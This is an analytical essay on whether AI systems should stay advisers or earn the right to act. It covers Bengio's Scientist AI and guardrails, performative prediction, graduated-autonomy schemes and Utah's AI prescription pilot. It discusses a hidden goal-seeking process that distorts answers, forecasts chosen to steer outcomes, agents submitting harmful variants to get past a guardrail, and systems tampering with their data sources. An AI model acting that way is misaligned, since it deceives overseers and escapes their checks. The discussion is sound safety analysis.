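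C should be small because of a requirement called consequence-invariance, which says that no part of the training may reward a predictor for what its answers bring about. Developers may not even choose between two saved versions of the network by comparing how many of their forecasts came true after release. They may add later events to the data for a future predictor, but only as ordinary records. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the formal version of this requirement is hard to check from a system's behaviour.

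The theorem also leaves out many problems, including misuse, malicious prompts, interactions among predictors, and honest mistakes caused by too little data. The paper gives requirements for the software that sorts facts from claims, but no finished algorithm. It advises against starting from an existing language model, which would already have learned to imitate people. The paper is best read as a specification for a safe predictor and an argument that meeting the specification would be enough to make a predictor safe.

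*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum post, argues that the design would fail in the same ways as agents. For example, a goal-seeking process could form unseen inside the network during training and give sensible explanations while distorting the answers that matter. Bengio and colleagues accept that a network might hold knowledge it can't put into words. They reply that a hidden goal-seeking process would have to either show up in the explanations or keep causing errors that training penalizes. The reply is reasonable, but it again relies on dangerous patterns being rare.

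### The predictor as a guardrail

Bengio and colleagues expect other people to build agents anyway, so they also want to use the predictor as a guardrail that checks an agent's proposed actions. In the 2025 design, the predictor first generates plausible interpretations of a safety rule, because a phrase such as "do no harm" can be read in several ways. It then estimates the probability that the proposed action would violate at least one interpretation. If the estimate is above a threshold, the guardrail rejects the action.

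Suppose an agent that runs a city's waterworks proposes a new disinfectant. The danger depends on what the old pipes are made of, and the predictor has three theories about the material.

| Theory | Posterior weight | Chance of harm if true | Weight × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pipes contain no lead | 0.70 | 0.001 | 0.0007 |
| A few joints contain lead | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.0025 |
| The pipes are lead, and the disinfectant would strip their protective crust | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.0300 |
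| Average over the theories | | | 0.0332 |

The average chance of harm across the theories is about 3.3%, so a guardrail with a 1% threshold blocks the change. A system that relied only on the most likely theory would estimate the chance at 0.1% and allow it. About 90% of the estimated risk comes from a theory that is probably false, which is why the design includes unlikely theories in the estimate.

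Averaging can still let a potentially disastrous change pass. If the lead-pipe theory had a weight of only 0.005, and the rest of its weight went to the second theory, the average would fall to 0.67% and the guardrail would allow the change. A more cautious rule discards theories below some cutoff weight and uses the highest chance of harm among the rest. With a cutoff of 0.001, the lead-pipe theory remains, so the estimate is 60% and the guardrail blocks the change.

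*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) gives the mathematics for such a rule. Suppose the true theory is among the candidates and δ is the chance of failure people will tolerate. If the cutoff is below δ times the true theory's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ the rule never discards the true theory. The highest estimate of harm among the remaining theories is then at least as high as the real chance of harm.

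The cutoff is hard to choose because nobody knows the true theory's prior weight. With a cutoff of 0.1, the rule would discard the lead-pipe theory even at its original weight of 0.05. The worst remaining estimate would be exactly 1%, and the change would pass although the plain average blocks it. If the true theory takes 20 bits to state, however, its prior weight is about one in a million, and a 1% tolerance for failure requires a cutoff of about one in 100 million. With a cutoff that low, the guardrail would block nearly everything until the data ruled out a great many strange theories, because almost any action would be disastrous under one that survived.

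The 2026 version instead compares the probability of harm if the system releases an answer with the probability if it withholds the answer. If a patient has a 5% chance of dying tonight whatever anyone does, a fixed 1% threshold would block every answer about him, but the comparison would allow any answer that does not change that chance.

A guardrail becomes an acting system once its verdict blocks actions automatically. It is then like the hospital system that holds up suspicious orders, and a wrong block can do just as much harm here. A rejection might instead hand control to a simpler AI or some other fallback, but someone must first have found one that is safe. The waterworks could keep the predictor a recommender by sending its estimate to an engineer who decides.

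The agent may also propose more than one action. If a guardrail passes one harmful proposal in 1,000, and its errors are independent, an agent that submits 1,000 harmful variants has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Bengio and colleagues say the guardrail must be at least as capable as the AI it checks. That would make it harder to fool, but someone would have to build a predictor as capable as the most capable agent.

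### Forecasts that change the outcome

A predictor with no goals can still affect events, because people respond to its forecasts. Perdomo and colleagues called this "performative prediction" in a 2020 paper of that name.

Suppose a regulator asks for the probability that a bank will fail this month and publishes the answer. Without a forecast, the probability would be 5%. Depositors ignore a forecast below 20%, but a higher one leads them to withdraw their money, which raises the probability of failure to 99%. Forecasts of 5% and 99% would therefore both be correct.

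A reward for accuracy would favour the forecast that causes the panic. When a forecast matches an event's probability p, its expected squared error is p × (1 − p), which is 0.0475 for the 5% forecast and 0.0099 for the 99% forecast. A developer who kept whichever version of the predictor had the smaller error in practice would tend to keep the one that ruined the bank. This is one reason the 2026 safety case forbids choosing between versions that way.

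Small choices of this kind can together steer outcomes. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a number that goes up or down by one at each step, where any forecast between 25% and 75% for a step up becomes the true probability. A predictor could drive the number to +5 by forecasting 75% whenever it was lower and 25% whenever it was higher. Consequence-invariance rules this out because the prior is symmetric between up and down, so any pull towards +5 would need a matching pull towards −5. It does not rule out a steady pull towards zero, because that pull is already symmetric.

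One remedy is to ask instead how likely the bank is to fail if nobody reads the answer. The only correct answer is then 5%. Armstrong and O'Rorke built this into the training of what they called a counterfactual oracle. A subsystem sometimes erases the oracle's answer before anyone sees it, and the oracle earns its reward only then. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) uses a diagram of causal influences to show why this works. What happens when people read the answer does not affect the reward, so the oracle has no incentive to shape it. Bengio and colleagues' 2025 proposal puts the assumption that nobody reads the answer in the question itself, for example by specifying that someone deletes the output at once.

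If the subsystem erases one answer in 100, the oracle learns from only one question in 100, and people must do without the erased answer and wait to see what happens. This is a bad way to learn about rare disasters, because some of the training examples would be disasters that a warning could have prevented.

The oracle also predicts what would happen if nobody saw its answer, which is useful for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that forecasts of danger ought to be self-negating, meaning that people act on them and prevent the danger. The oracle can give a dam an 80% chance of bursting even if engineers will read the forecast and repair the dam in time. But the engineers may also want to know whether the warning will set off a stampede, and the oracle is designed to leave out the effects of its own answer.

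Sometimes the assumption conflicts with everything the predictor has learned. A conditional probability is a ratio:

P(failure, given no readers) = P(failure and no readers) ÷ P(no readers)

If the regulator has always published the forecasts, and every theory treats publication as certain, both quantities on the right are zero. All answers then fit the training objective equally well, so the remedy doesn't remove the freedom it was meant to remove. Bengio and colleagues suggest rejecting impossible or extremely unlikely assumptions, and having a second copy of the predictor check whether releasing the answer would do harm.

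In the 2026 paper, the predictor accounts for the influence of its answers. The surrounding software looks for forecasts that remain correct after release. When there are several, as with the bank, the software chooses between the possible futures instead of the network, using written criteria that people can audit. It could pick 5% because that forecast is safer.

When people's reactions would make any forecast wrong, the software may choose the one that misses by least, which can lead to a bad outcome. Suppose engineers repair a dam only if the forecast risk of failure is above 50%, and repairs cut the risk from 80% to 10%. A forecast of 50% leads to no repairs and misses by 30 points. Any higher forecast leads to repairs and misses by more than 40, so the closest forecast leaves the dam unrepaired. Comparing what happens if the 50% forecast is released with what happens if it is withheld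 doesn't reveal the problem, because the risk is 80% either way. Asking the software what would happen if nobody read its forecast works better here, because its answer of 80% gets the dam repaired. The software could instead choose whichever forecast saves the dam, but it would then be choosing what to tell people in order to influence what they do.

### Turning a predictor into an agent

Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent. The user would write a program that repeatedly prompts it to predict what an agent with a certain goal would do next, carries out the answer, and adds the result to the next prompt. Someone at a waterworks, for example, might request predictions of what a manager who wanted to cut costs would do, and connect the answers to the pumps. The predictor has no memory or goal of its own, but the program stores the results,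 the prompt contains the goal, and the connection to the pumps lets the system act.

Their answer is to place a guardrail on questions as well as answers, restrict access to the predictor, and pass laws against misuse. These measures all limit how people may use the system. Building a predictor without goals therefore can't replace limits on what the system is permitted to do, because whoever writes the surrounding program decides whether the whole system acts. Building it this way can, however, protect against goals that nobody chose. If the waterworks starts cutting costs dangerously, an investigator can find the instruction in the program and the person who wrote it, which might be impossible if the goal had formed inside a network during training.

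Scientist AI's supporters don't all want it to remain an adviser. The 2025 paper proposed using it to study whether anyone can design a safe superintelligent agent. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press release for the safety case, describes separate code that would run searches and use tools when the system needed to act. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who interviewed Bengio, says the biggest practical objection used to be that the world wants agents, but that Bengio now believes he can turn the predictor into a capable agent while keeping its safety guarantees. The 2026 theorem covers only the predictor, not the safety of agents built on it. The proposal therefore places a permanent limit on the predictor alone, and people could accept all of it and still let the complete system act.

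### Objections from Yudkowsky and Gwern

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the institute that Karnofsky was criticizing, answered him in *Reply to Holden on "Tool AI"* (2012). He argued that calling a system a "tool" makes the problem look much easier than it is. A driver can judge a route at a glance because she cares about only a few of its consequences, such as the time it takes. A plan to cure a disease might have millions of consequences, so the tool would have to select which ones to show. To select well, it would need a good model of what people care about, and building that model is much of the work of giving an agent the right goals. A plan can also be dangerous to follow even if the software that found it pursues no goals.

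Scientist AI avoids part of this objection because people ask it about particular statements. An engineer can ask for the probability that a disinfectant will put lead in the water, so the predictor doesn't have to infer that she cares about lead. But she has to think of the question, and if she asks only about cost and taste, the city could still be poisoned even if every answer is accurate. She could ask whether the change will cause any serious harm, but the answer depends on how the predictor interprets "serious harm", which is why the guardrail uses several interpretations.

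The objection is stronger when people use the predictor to search for plans. Suppose one plan in 10,000 is dangerous in a way the predictor misses, and the same error makes the predictor rate that plan unusually highly. A search through a million plans would include about 100 of these, and they would rank near the top. Bengio and colleagues concede that picking plans with a high probability of success might mimic the pursuit of reward and reintroduce its dangers. They rely on the guardrail to catch such plans, but a guardrail built from the same predictor could miss the same dangers.

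The essayist Gwern Branwen made two further arguments in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the first of them economic. A tool has to wait for a person, who is slow and expensive, so an agent that does the same job is worth more. A trading program that needs approval for every order will usually act too late, and its owner will be tempted to drop the approval step, especially if competitors already have.

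This matters more when decisions are frequent. A chemical plant that makes ten irreversible decisions a year can have an engineer spend a full day on each, which takes two working weeks in total. A hospital with 100,000 dose changes would need more than 8,000 hours to spend five minutes on each. Gwern's economic argument is therefore weak for rare, serious decisions, where the case for a permanent limit is strongest. It is stronger when each decision looks routine and only a few turn out to be irreversible.

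His other argument is that agents learn better. An agent can choose which data to study, which experiment to run and how long to work on a problem. A system that can't choose its data does much of its training on things it has already learned. If so, even a user who wants only answers would get the best ones from an agent.

Bengio and colleagues reply that a predictor can help choose experiments without pursuing a goal. It can calculate how much each experiment is expected to reduce uncertainty about which theory is correct. Suppose two theories are equally likely. An experiment that gives a positive result 90% of the time under one theory and 10% under the other yields about 0.53 bits of information on average, out of the 1 bit needed to determine which is correct. An experiment that comes out positive half the time under both yields none. People would then run the more informative experiment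 and add the result to the data.

This answers part of the argument, but choosing experiments for what they will reveal is a mild form of choosing actions for their results. Bengio and colleagues see a risk that a system designing experiments would tamper with the source of its information, and they propose excluding experiments that do this from those it may consider. They also argued in 2026 that their predictor need not predict any worse than a language model trained with the same data and computing power, because labelling claims as claims removes no information. That comparison assumes both systems learn from the same data, whereas Gwern's agent chooses its own.

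AlphaGo, the program that defeated the best human Go players, became superhuman by practising on games generated from the rules. Bengio and colleagues cite it to show how far a system can get with simulated experience once it has a good model of the world. The rules of Go are a complete model of the game, so the program could work out what a move would do without testing anything outside the computer. A predictor studying a new drug has no such rules, and must wait for people to give the drug to patients and report what happened.

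## The case for letting systems earn the right to act

A system that makes predictions about drugs but leaves the testing to people is useful only if someone acts on its predictions. Opponents of permanent limits argue that once a system has shown it can do the job, it should be allowed to take that step itself. Hospitals already do this with junior doctors, who start under supervision and gain independence as their seniors see them get things right.

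Opponents of a permanent limit argue that if a record of good decisions is a reason to trust a doctor, it should also be a reason to trust a machine, yet under the limit that record would never count. They also argue that people die because of the delays the limit causes.

### Promotion by results

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, set out a detailed version of the first argument in *The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026). The framework uses zero trust, a computer security principle of trusting nobody by default and continuing to check. Every AI agent starts at the lowest of four levels, which are named after job titles.

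| Level | What the agent may do | Role | Minimum before promotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intern | Read data, report and flag problems | Observer | 2 weeks |
| Junior | Recommend actions, and carry them out once a person approves | Recommender | 4 weeks, with people accepting over 95% of its recommendations |
| Senior | Carry out permitted types of action and notify people | Acting system | 8 weeks with no critical incident |
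| Principal | Run its own domain and refer unusual cases to people | Acting system | No higher level |

An agent could therefore go from reading records to running its domain in 14 weeks. At each promotion it must pass five gates:

- **Performance.** The agent must serve its minimum time. It also needs accuracy above 95% to become a Senior and above 99% to become a Principal.
- **Security.** Every candidate undergoes a vulnerability assessment and a configuration audit. Testers try to break into a would-be Senior, and a would-be Principal also faces adversarial testing.
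- **Business value.** The organization must define success and measure a baseline. From Senior upwards, it must also calculate the return on its investment.
- **Incident record.** The agent must have had no critical incidents at its current level.
- **Sign-off.** The technical and business owners approve every promotion. The security team joins them for Senior and Principal, and a risk committee for Principal.

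Agents can also move down a level. Any significant incident automatically demotes an agent at the Principal level, and people must be able to shut an agent off in under a second.

The Cloud Security Alliance gives one example of the ladder in use. After a near miss with an automated workflow that had too many permissions, a healthcare IT team introduced an agent as an Intern for two weeks, then promoted it to Junior for the next four. People approved more than 95% of its recommendations unchanged. The account ends with a person still approving every action, so it describes a successful recommender and offers no evidence about agents that act alone.

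The 95% threshold also gives every recommendation equal weight. An agent could get 97 routine requests right and three dangerous ones wrong and still pass. If its reviewers caught those three errors, no incident would hold it back either.

*Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, describes a faster scheme. AWS objects to the usual choice between full access, which is risky because agents fail unpredictably, and read-only access, which wastes most of what an agent can do. Its system scores each agent from 0 to 100 based on the agent's last 50 actions. Accuracy makes up 25% of the score, efficiency 15%, and safety, consistency and compliance 20% each.

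| Tier | Score range | Score needed to enter | Permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1, probation | 0–40 | None | Read and list only |
| T2, supervised | 41–70 | 46 | Write as well, with a person approving high-risk actions |
| T3, trusted | 71–90 | 76 | Execute and modify, with anomalies flagged for review |
| T4, autonomous | 91–100 | 96 | Full access, with an audit afterwards |

Promotion is deliberately slow. An agent's safety score must stay above the entry threshold for the whole 50-action window, and that threshold is five points above the bottom of the tier so that an agent near the boundary doesn't move repeatedly between tiers. Demotion is immediate if the score falls below a separate floor or the system detects malicious instructions inserted into the agent's input. Rejections by operators also limit the score. If they reject 30% of an agent's proposals, its score can't exceed 70.

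The separate safety floor matters because an average can hide a dangerous weakness. An agent that scored 40 for safety and 100 for everything else would average 88, which would qualify it for T3 if there were no floor. Accuracy has no such floor, so an agent could get full access with 85 for accuracy and 100 for everything else, an average of just over 96.

There is also no minimum time at each tier, so an agent that handles hundreds of requests a day might qualify for promotion within a day. No tier is limited to making recommendations, so an agent goes straight from reading data to making low-risk changes without asking.

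Both schemes come from organizations with an interest in deployment. The framework's author runs a company that offers implementation help, training and certification for it, and the AWS design is built from AWS products. That doesn't make either scheme wrong, but neither organization has much reason to tell a customer that an agent should never act.

Neither scheme specifies a decision that stays closed to an agent however well it performs, though both could easily include one. The Cloud Security Alliance requires an explicit list of permitted actions, so an organization could leave "delete the backups" off the list at every level. In the AWS design, a single prohibition overrides any number of permissions, so an operator could write one that stays in force after every promotion. The difficult part is deciding which actions to prohibit, and neither scheme includes guidance on that.

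This gap matters most for irreversible actions. AWS acknowledges that evaluating an action afterwards can't undo its damage, so its design checks actions before they run and saves the earlier state to help with recovery. But an agent can be demoted only after the checks have missed an error, so if that error kills a patient, demotion can protect only later patients.

### The price of asking first

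The argument from lost lives needs a way to compare mistakes with delays. Suppose that a system acting alone makes a harmful error with probability pA, and that the error causes a loss L. Its expected loss is pA × L. If a person decides on the system's advice, the probability of a harmful error changes to pH. But some good actions will come late or never happen, which adds an expected loss D. Advising is better than acting only if

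(pA − pH) × L > D

The left side is the harm the person prevents by deciding, and the right side is the harm caused by having to ask her.

The table applies this to a hospital, with invented figures. Losses are in days of healthy life. Harmful errors occur in 5 out of 10,000 decisions when the system acts alone and in 2 out of 10,000 when a person decides, so the difference is 0.0003 throughout.

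| Decision | L | Harm prevented by asking | D | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change a dose by day, with doctors nearby | 5,000 | 1.5 | 0.2 | Advise |
| Change a dose at night, with one busy doctor | 5,000 | 1.5 | 2 | Act |
| Close the main oxygen valve for repairs | 1,000,000 | 300 | 2 | Advise |
| Renew a prescription with three weeks of tablets left | 5,000 | 1.5 | 0.001 | Advise |

The first two rows describe the same system making the same kind of decision, yet it should advise during the day and act at night unless the hospital hires more night doctors.

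Asking the person about the oxygen valve is worthwhile because L is very large. Even if she prevented only one harmful error in 100,000 decisions, asking her would save 10 days of healthy life on average, five times the loss from delaying the repairs. D is very small for the prescription because the patient loses almost nothing by waiting, so a doctor's decision is worthwhile if it prevents more than one harmful error in five million.

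Both results assume that the person reduces the number of harmful errors. If she doesn't, the left side is zero or negative, so no value of L makes advising better, and high stakes favour letting the system act.

This could happen simply because the system improves. In 100,000 dose changes, the hospital's system would make 50 harmful errors if it acted alone. Suppose a doctor catches 35 of them but introduces 5 of her own by rejecting sound advice or altering a correct dose. That leaves 20, which matches the rate in the table. Now suppose developers make the system ten times more accurate, so it makes only 5 harmful errors. If the doctor catches the same share, an average of 1.5 remain, but she still adds her own 5, for a total of 6.5. The hospital would be safer letting the system act alone, even if she could decide instantly.

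I think this is the best argument against a permanent limit, because it applies even when the stakes are high and there is plenty of time.

It depends on several assumptions. The doctor must keep catching the same share of errors, and her own mistakes must not become rarer as the advice improves. The calculation also treats every error as equally harmful. If the system's errors were ten times as harmful as the doctor's, perhaps because one fault could affect a whole ward, the system alone would cause 50 units of harm, compared with 20 with the doctor, and the hospital should keep asking her. Someone also has to know pA, and four weeks or 50 actions may not be enough to estimate it.

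### When nobody has time to answer

A large L doesn't justify limiting a system to advice unless D stays small, and in an emergency D grows. Suppose a fighter pilot blacks out in a tight turn and his aircraft heads for the ground. He can't act on a warning, but software that can fly the aircraft could level it.

Here, waiting risks the same loss as a wrong action. If pilots fail to respond to the warning in one dive out of ten, D is 0.1 × L. The L on each side then cancels, which leaves

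pA − pH > 0.1

Warnings are better only if automatic recovery would cause at least one extra crash in every ten dives, whether the aircraft carries one person or 300. The size of the possible disaster is no argument for a permanent limit in a case like this, because the disaster is just as large if nobody acts.

A person can also make things worse by stepping in. Suppose two airliners are converging, and their onboard devices have issued coordinated instructions for one to climb and the other to descend. A controller with an older radar picture tells the first crew to descend. If that crew obeys him while the second follows its device, both aircraft will descend. The crews need a rule, settled in advance, about which instruction takes priority, and a general preference for human judgment would give them the wrong one.

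Supporters of a permanent limit can accept these cases and still keep most of the limit. They reply that such software is narrow, that its action is the safe default, or that delay would be fatal. Recovery software does one thing in one kind of situation, so engineers can test it thoroughly. Level flight is nearly always safer than a dive, and the software cannot consult an unconscious pilot. These reasons do not justify letting the same aircraft choose a target.

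The reply is a good one, but it needs to specify which of a system's outputs are safe defaults. In a clinic far from any eye specialist, a system might photograph the retinas of people with diabetes and decide who needs treatment. If it refers a healthy patient, she makes an unnecessary trip. If it tells a patient with early disease to come back in a year, she may lose some of her sight. Only referral is therefore a safe default. A careful limit might let the system refer patients by itself but require a person to confirm each all-clear, which would send most of the work back to the specialists the clinic doesn't have.

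### Prescription renewals in Utah

Prescription renewal only partly fits the reply. The task is narrow, but continuing a drug is a safe default only if nothing important has changed, and many patients can request a renewal before they run out. Utah is now testing whether an AI system can earn the right to renew prescriptions.

On January 6, 2026, the Utah Department of Commerce announced a pilot for AI prescription renewals, describing it as the first state-approved programme of its kind in the country (*Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, 2026). Doctronic, the state's partner, is a health technology company whose AI system answers patients' medical questions. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic Final Agreement* (2026), the state does not enforce certain licensing rules for 12 months, with one possible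 extension of up to 12 more.

A patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or its label. The system checks a national record of dispensed prescriptions, then asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies and changes in her health. It may renew the drug for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a new drug or change a dose. It refers complicated cases to a doctor, and the patient or the pharmacist can also ask for one.

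The list of permitted drugs has about 190 entries, including treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the list excludes controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics, and drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that pain management drugs are also excluded, but the agreement's list includes ibuprofen, naproxen and several other common painkillers.

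The exclusion of drugs that need monitoring is less clear than it sounds. According to the memorandum, recent kidney results matter for metformin, a diabetes drug on the list. The national dispensing record shows what a pharmacy supplied but doesn't reliably include laboratory results. So a patient whose kidneys have begun to fail could ask for the same dose as before, and the system might miss the change unless she knew about it and mentioned it.

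The agreement moves the system towards acting alone in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, doctors review every renewal afterwards. From then on, they review 5–10% of renewals each month. The signed agreement sets the first threshold in patients, although Becker's describes it as 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, which would mean many more reviews.

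The agreement also lists what the company must measure, such as how often doctors agree with the system, but it sets no pass mark. As written, the phases depend on the number of patients. The state can add safeguards or end the agreement at any time, so officials don't have to let the system advance just because it has reached the required number of patients.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported seven months after launch that the pilot had not moved past its first phase. In the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred 28% to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommendations and wanted more information about the rest. They thought 69% of the referrals were appropriate and 31% overly cautious.

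A second doctor reviewed the cases where the first had wanted more information. If approval by either doctor counts as agreement, the rate rises to 97%. This figure favors the system, because the second doctor didn't review the cases the first had approved, so the second review could only raise the rate. The choice of rate could decide whether the system is promoted, since only the higher one meets the Cloud Security Alliance's threshold of 95%.

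Disagreement doesn't necessarily mean the system was wrong. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, reports that doctors agreed with the system about as often as they agreed with each other. But those doctors work with Doctronic, and the sample is small. The state has started an independent evaluation.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said about three months into the pilot that it had received no reports of serious safety incidents (*Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*). Outside testers had found possible weaknesses when users deliberately tried to manipulate the system. Because a doctor authorized every prescription, the lack of serious incident reports mostly shows that the system works as a recommender.

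In April the medical licensing board called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately, complaining that it had learned of the agreement only after the launch. The board also argued that a renewal requires a fresh clinical assessment, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. In its *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce pointed out that a licensed doctor was approving every renewal. That answers the worry about the first phase but does little to address the later ones, which are the point of the pilot.

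The state bases its own case on the harm of missed medication, and its May memorandum cites estimates linking it to about 125,000 US deaths a year. The memorandum also argues that regulators should compare the system with ordinary practice. Covering doctors often approve renewals from a queue with little individual review, and pharmacists in most states can supply an emergency refill from the dispensing record. Holding the AI system to a higher standard could leave patients without their drugs and make them no safer.

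The comparison with ordinary practice is fair, but the memorandum acknowledges that the pilot serves patients with long-term illnesses, for whom a full medical history matters most. The state still decided not to recommend compulsory access to full medical records, partly because an estimated 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. It preferred that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept a free video appointment, and record the reasons if they declined.

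The figure of 125,000 deaths is much less useful for deciding whether the system should act alone. In the condition above, D is the loss from waiting for a doctor to approve the system's advice, not the loss from having no system. The first phase already lets a patient apply at midnight without an appointment. If a doctor approves the renewal the next morning and the patient has a week of tablets left, D is close to zero. If she has run out, a Utah pharmacist can often supply up to 30 days of a drug that isn't a controlled substance.

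Supporters of the pilot could answer that doctors' time is the bottleneck. Doctronic charges $4 for a renewal, according to Becker's Hospital Review, and that fee can't pay for much of a doctor's time. If reviews limited how many patients the service could take, some would go without their drugs, and D would include the harm to them. The argument is serious, but judging it requires figures on how many patients would miss out. In its three-month update, the state said it didn't yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases.

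The pilot has also shown how no one may be held responsible when a system acts. Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. It also proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list and having the system ask patients on blood thinners about bleeding before every refill.

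Unlike the two industry schemes, the Utah agreement bars the system from some decisions in every phase, including new prescriptions, dose changes and all controlled substances. These limits may not be permanent. One of Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that he hoped to add some injectable drugs once the system had proved safe. Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law, has warned of "scope creep", in which a company makes large changes to an approved system without facing the same scrutiny again.

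Federal regulators seem unlikely to set limits. The US Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press in *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). On October 5, Utah announced three more pilots, described in Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). One company, like Doctronic, will renew prescriptions, from a list of about 148 drugs according to FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*. Another will draw up physiotherapy plans.

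The third company, Nolla Health, goes further because its system can prescribe certain acne treatments to patients who have never had them. Doctors will check those prescriptions at first, but may later review some only after they are issued. Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) reported in October that a doctor still had to approve every Doctronic renewal.

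## Whether a track record can show that a system is safe enough

Utah plans to let its prescription renewal system act once enough patients have used it. That may be reasonable for blood pressure tablets. But where a single error would be a catastrophe, a record of good recommendations has to be extremely long before it is much evidence of safety. We can calculate how long with a simple formula.

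### The rule of three

Suppose a system makes n independent decisions without a failure. If each decision has a chance p of failing, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually reject any value of p that would make the run less than 5% likely, so the highest value they can't reject satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

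p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, after n decisions without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. The true rate may be far lower, but the failure-free record alone can't show that.

AWS's promotion scheme uses a record of 50 actions. Even if all 50 are flawless, the true failure rate could be as high as 5.8%. The first phase in Utah covers 250 patients, and one flawless renewal for each would still leave room for a failure rate of up to 1.2%. Showing that a rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 flawless decisions. A hospital that changes 300 doses a day would need two years and nine months to make that many.

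Even an error rate of 1 in 100,000 may be too high for a hospital that busy. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10 million would require 30 million changes without an error, which would take 274 years.

A single failure raises the bound from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the hospital would need roughly 474,000 changes instead of 300,000 to meet the easier standard.

If the system acts during the trial, its errors can kill patients. A system with a true fatal error rate of exactly 1 in 100,000 would kill three patients on average over 300,000 changes. A system would need a true rate of about 1 in 5.8 million, nearly 60 times better than the required standard, to have a 95% chance of completing the trial without a death. Running the system as a recommender avoids most of these deaths, because a doctor can stop a bad dose and still count it as a failure.

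Common measures of AI performance involve much higher failure rates than these. A test that reports the hardest tasks an agent completes 50% or 80% of the time describes failure rates of 1 in 2 or 1 in 5. Fourteen flawless attempts are enough to show a success rate above 80%. A failure rate of 1 in 100,000 is 20,000 times lower than 1 in 5, and an agent's results at one level are a poor guide to its results at the other.

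### What an acceptance rate measures

Using the rule of three requires knowing which decisions were failures. Promotion schemes often count how many recommendations the reviewer accepted, but that measures agreement with the reviewer, not correctness.

Suppose a system recommends 10,000 dose changes, of which 100 are harmful. A careful doctor rejects 70 of the harmful ones and 200 sound ones, so the acceptance rate is 97.3%. A less careful doctor rejects 20 harmful ones and 50 sound ones, so the acceptance rate is 99.3%, although the system is no better and more patients are harmed. If the system needed a 98% acceptance rate before it could act without approval, it would qualify only under the less careful doctor.

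The hospital could instead look at what happened to the patients. This works for some accepted recommendations, but a patient may get worse for other reasons, or the harm may take years to appear. When the doctor rejects a recommended dose, nobody finds out what it would have done.

Independent experts could judge each case without seeing the system's answer. At five minutes a case, 300,000 cases would take one person 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work. The experts would also make mistakes. If they misjudged one case in 1,000, they would make about 300 errors, and nobody could pick out the three real failures expected at a rate of 1 in 100,000.

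### Aircraft software and driverless cars

Engineers faced this problem long before today's AI. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered an aircraft system whose chance of failing on a ten-hour flight must be at most one in a billion. On average, such a system runs for about ten billion hours before it fails. Testers would wait 1.14 million years for the first failure if they ran one copy, or 114 years if they ran 10,000.

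Testing can still take too long if engineers fix each fault as it appears and project the improvement forwards, a method some hoped would avoid the wait. Butler and Finelli tried it with data from an experimental program, whose chance of failing on each input dropped from 98% to below 0.1% as testers removed its first six bugs. Even if the trend continued perfectly, testers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the aircraft standard, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

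Testing tends to reveal the faults that cause errors most often first, so the remaining ones take longer and longer to find. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

They also calculated what a clean run should lead someone to expect if she knows nothing else about the program. After t₀ hours without a failure,

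chance of another t hours without failure = t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

With no other evidence, a program that has run perfectly for 1,000 hours has only an even chance of running perfectly for another 1,000, and about a 1 in 1,000 chance of lasting a million more. Someone with good reasons to trust the program can be more optimistic, but most of their confidence comes from those reasons. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of a tester who wants even odds of a million hours without failure after testing for only 1,000. She must more or less believe the program is that reliable before she starts testing.

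*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND report, applied similar reasoning to driverless cars. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are at least that safe, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take a hundred cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. To estimate the cars' death rate to within 20%, testers would need to see about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

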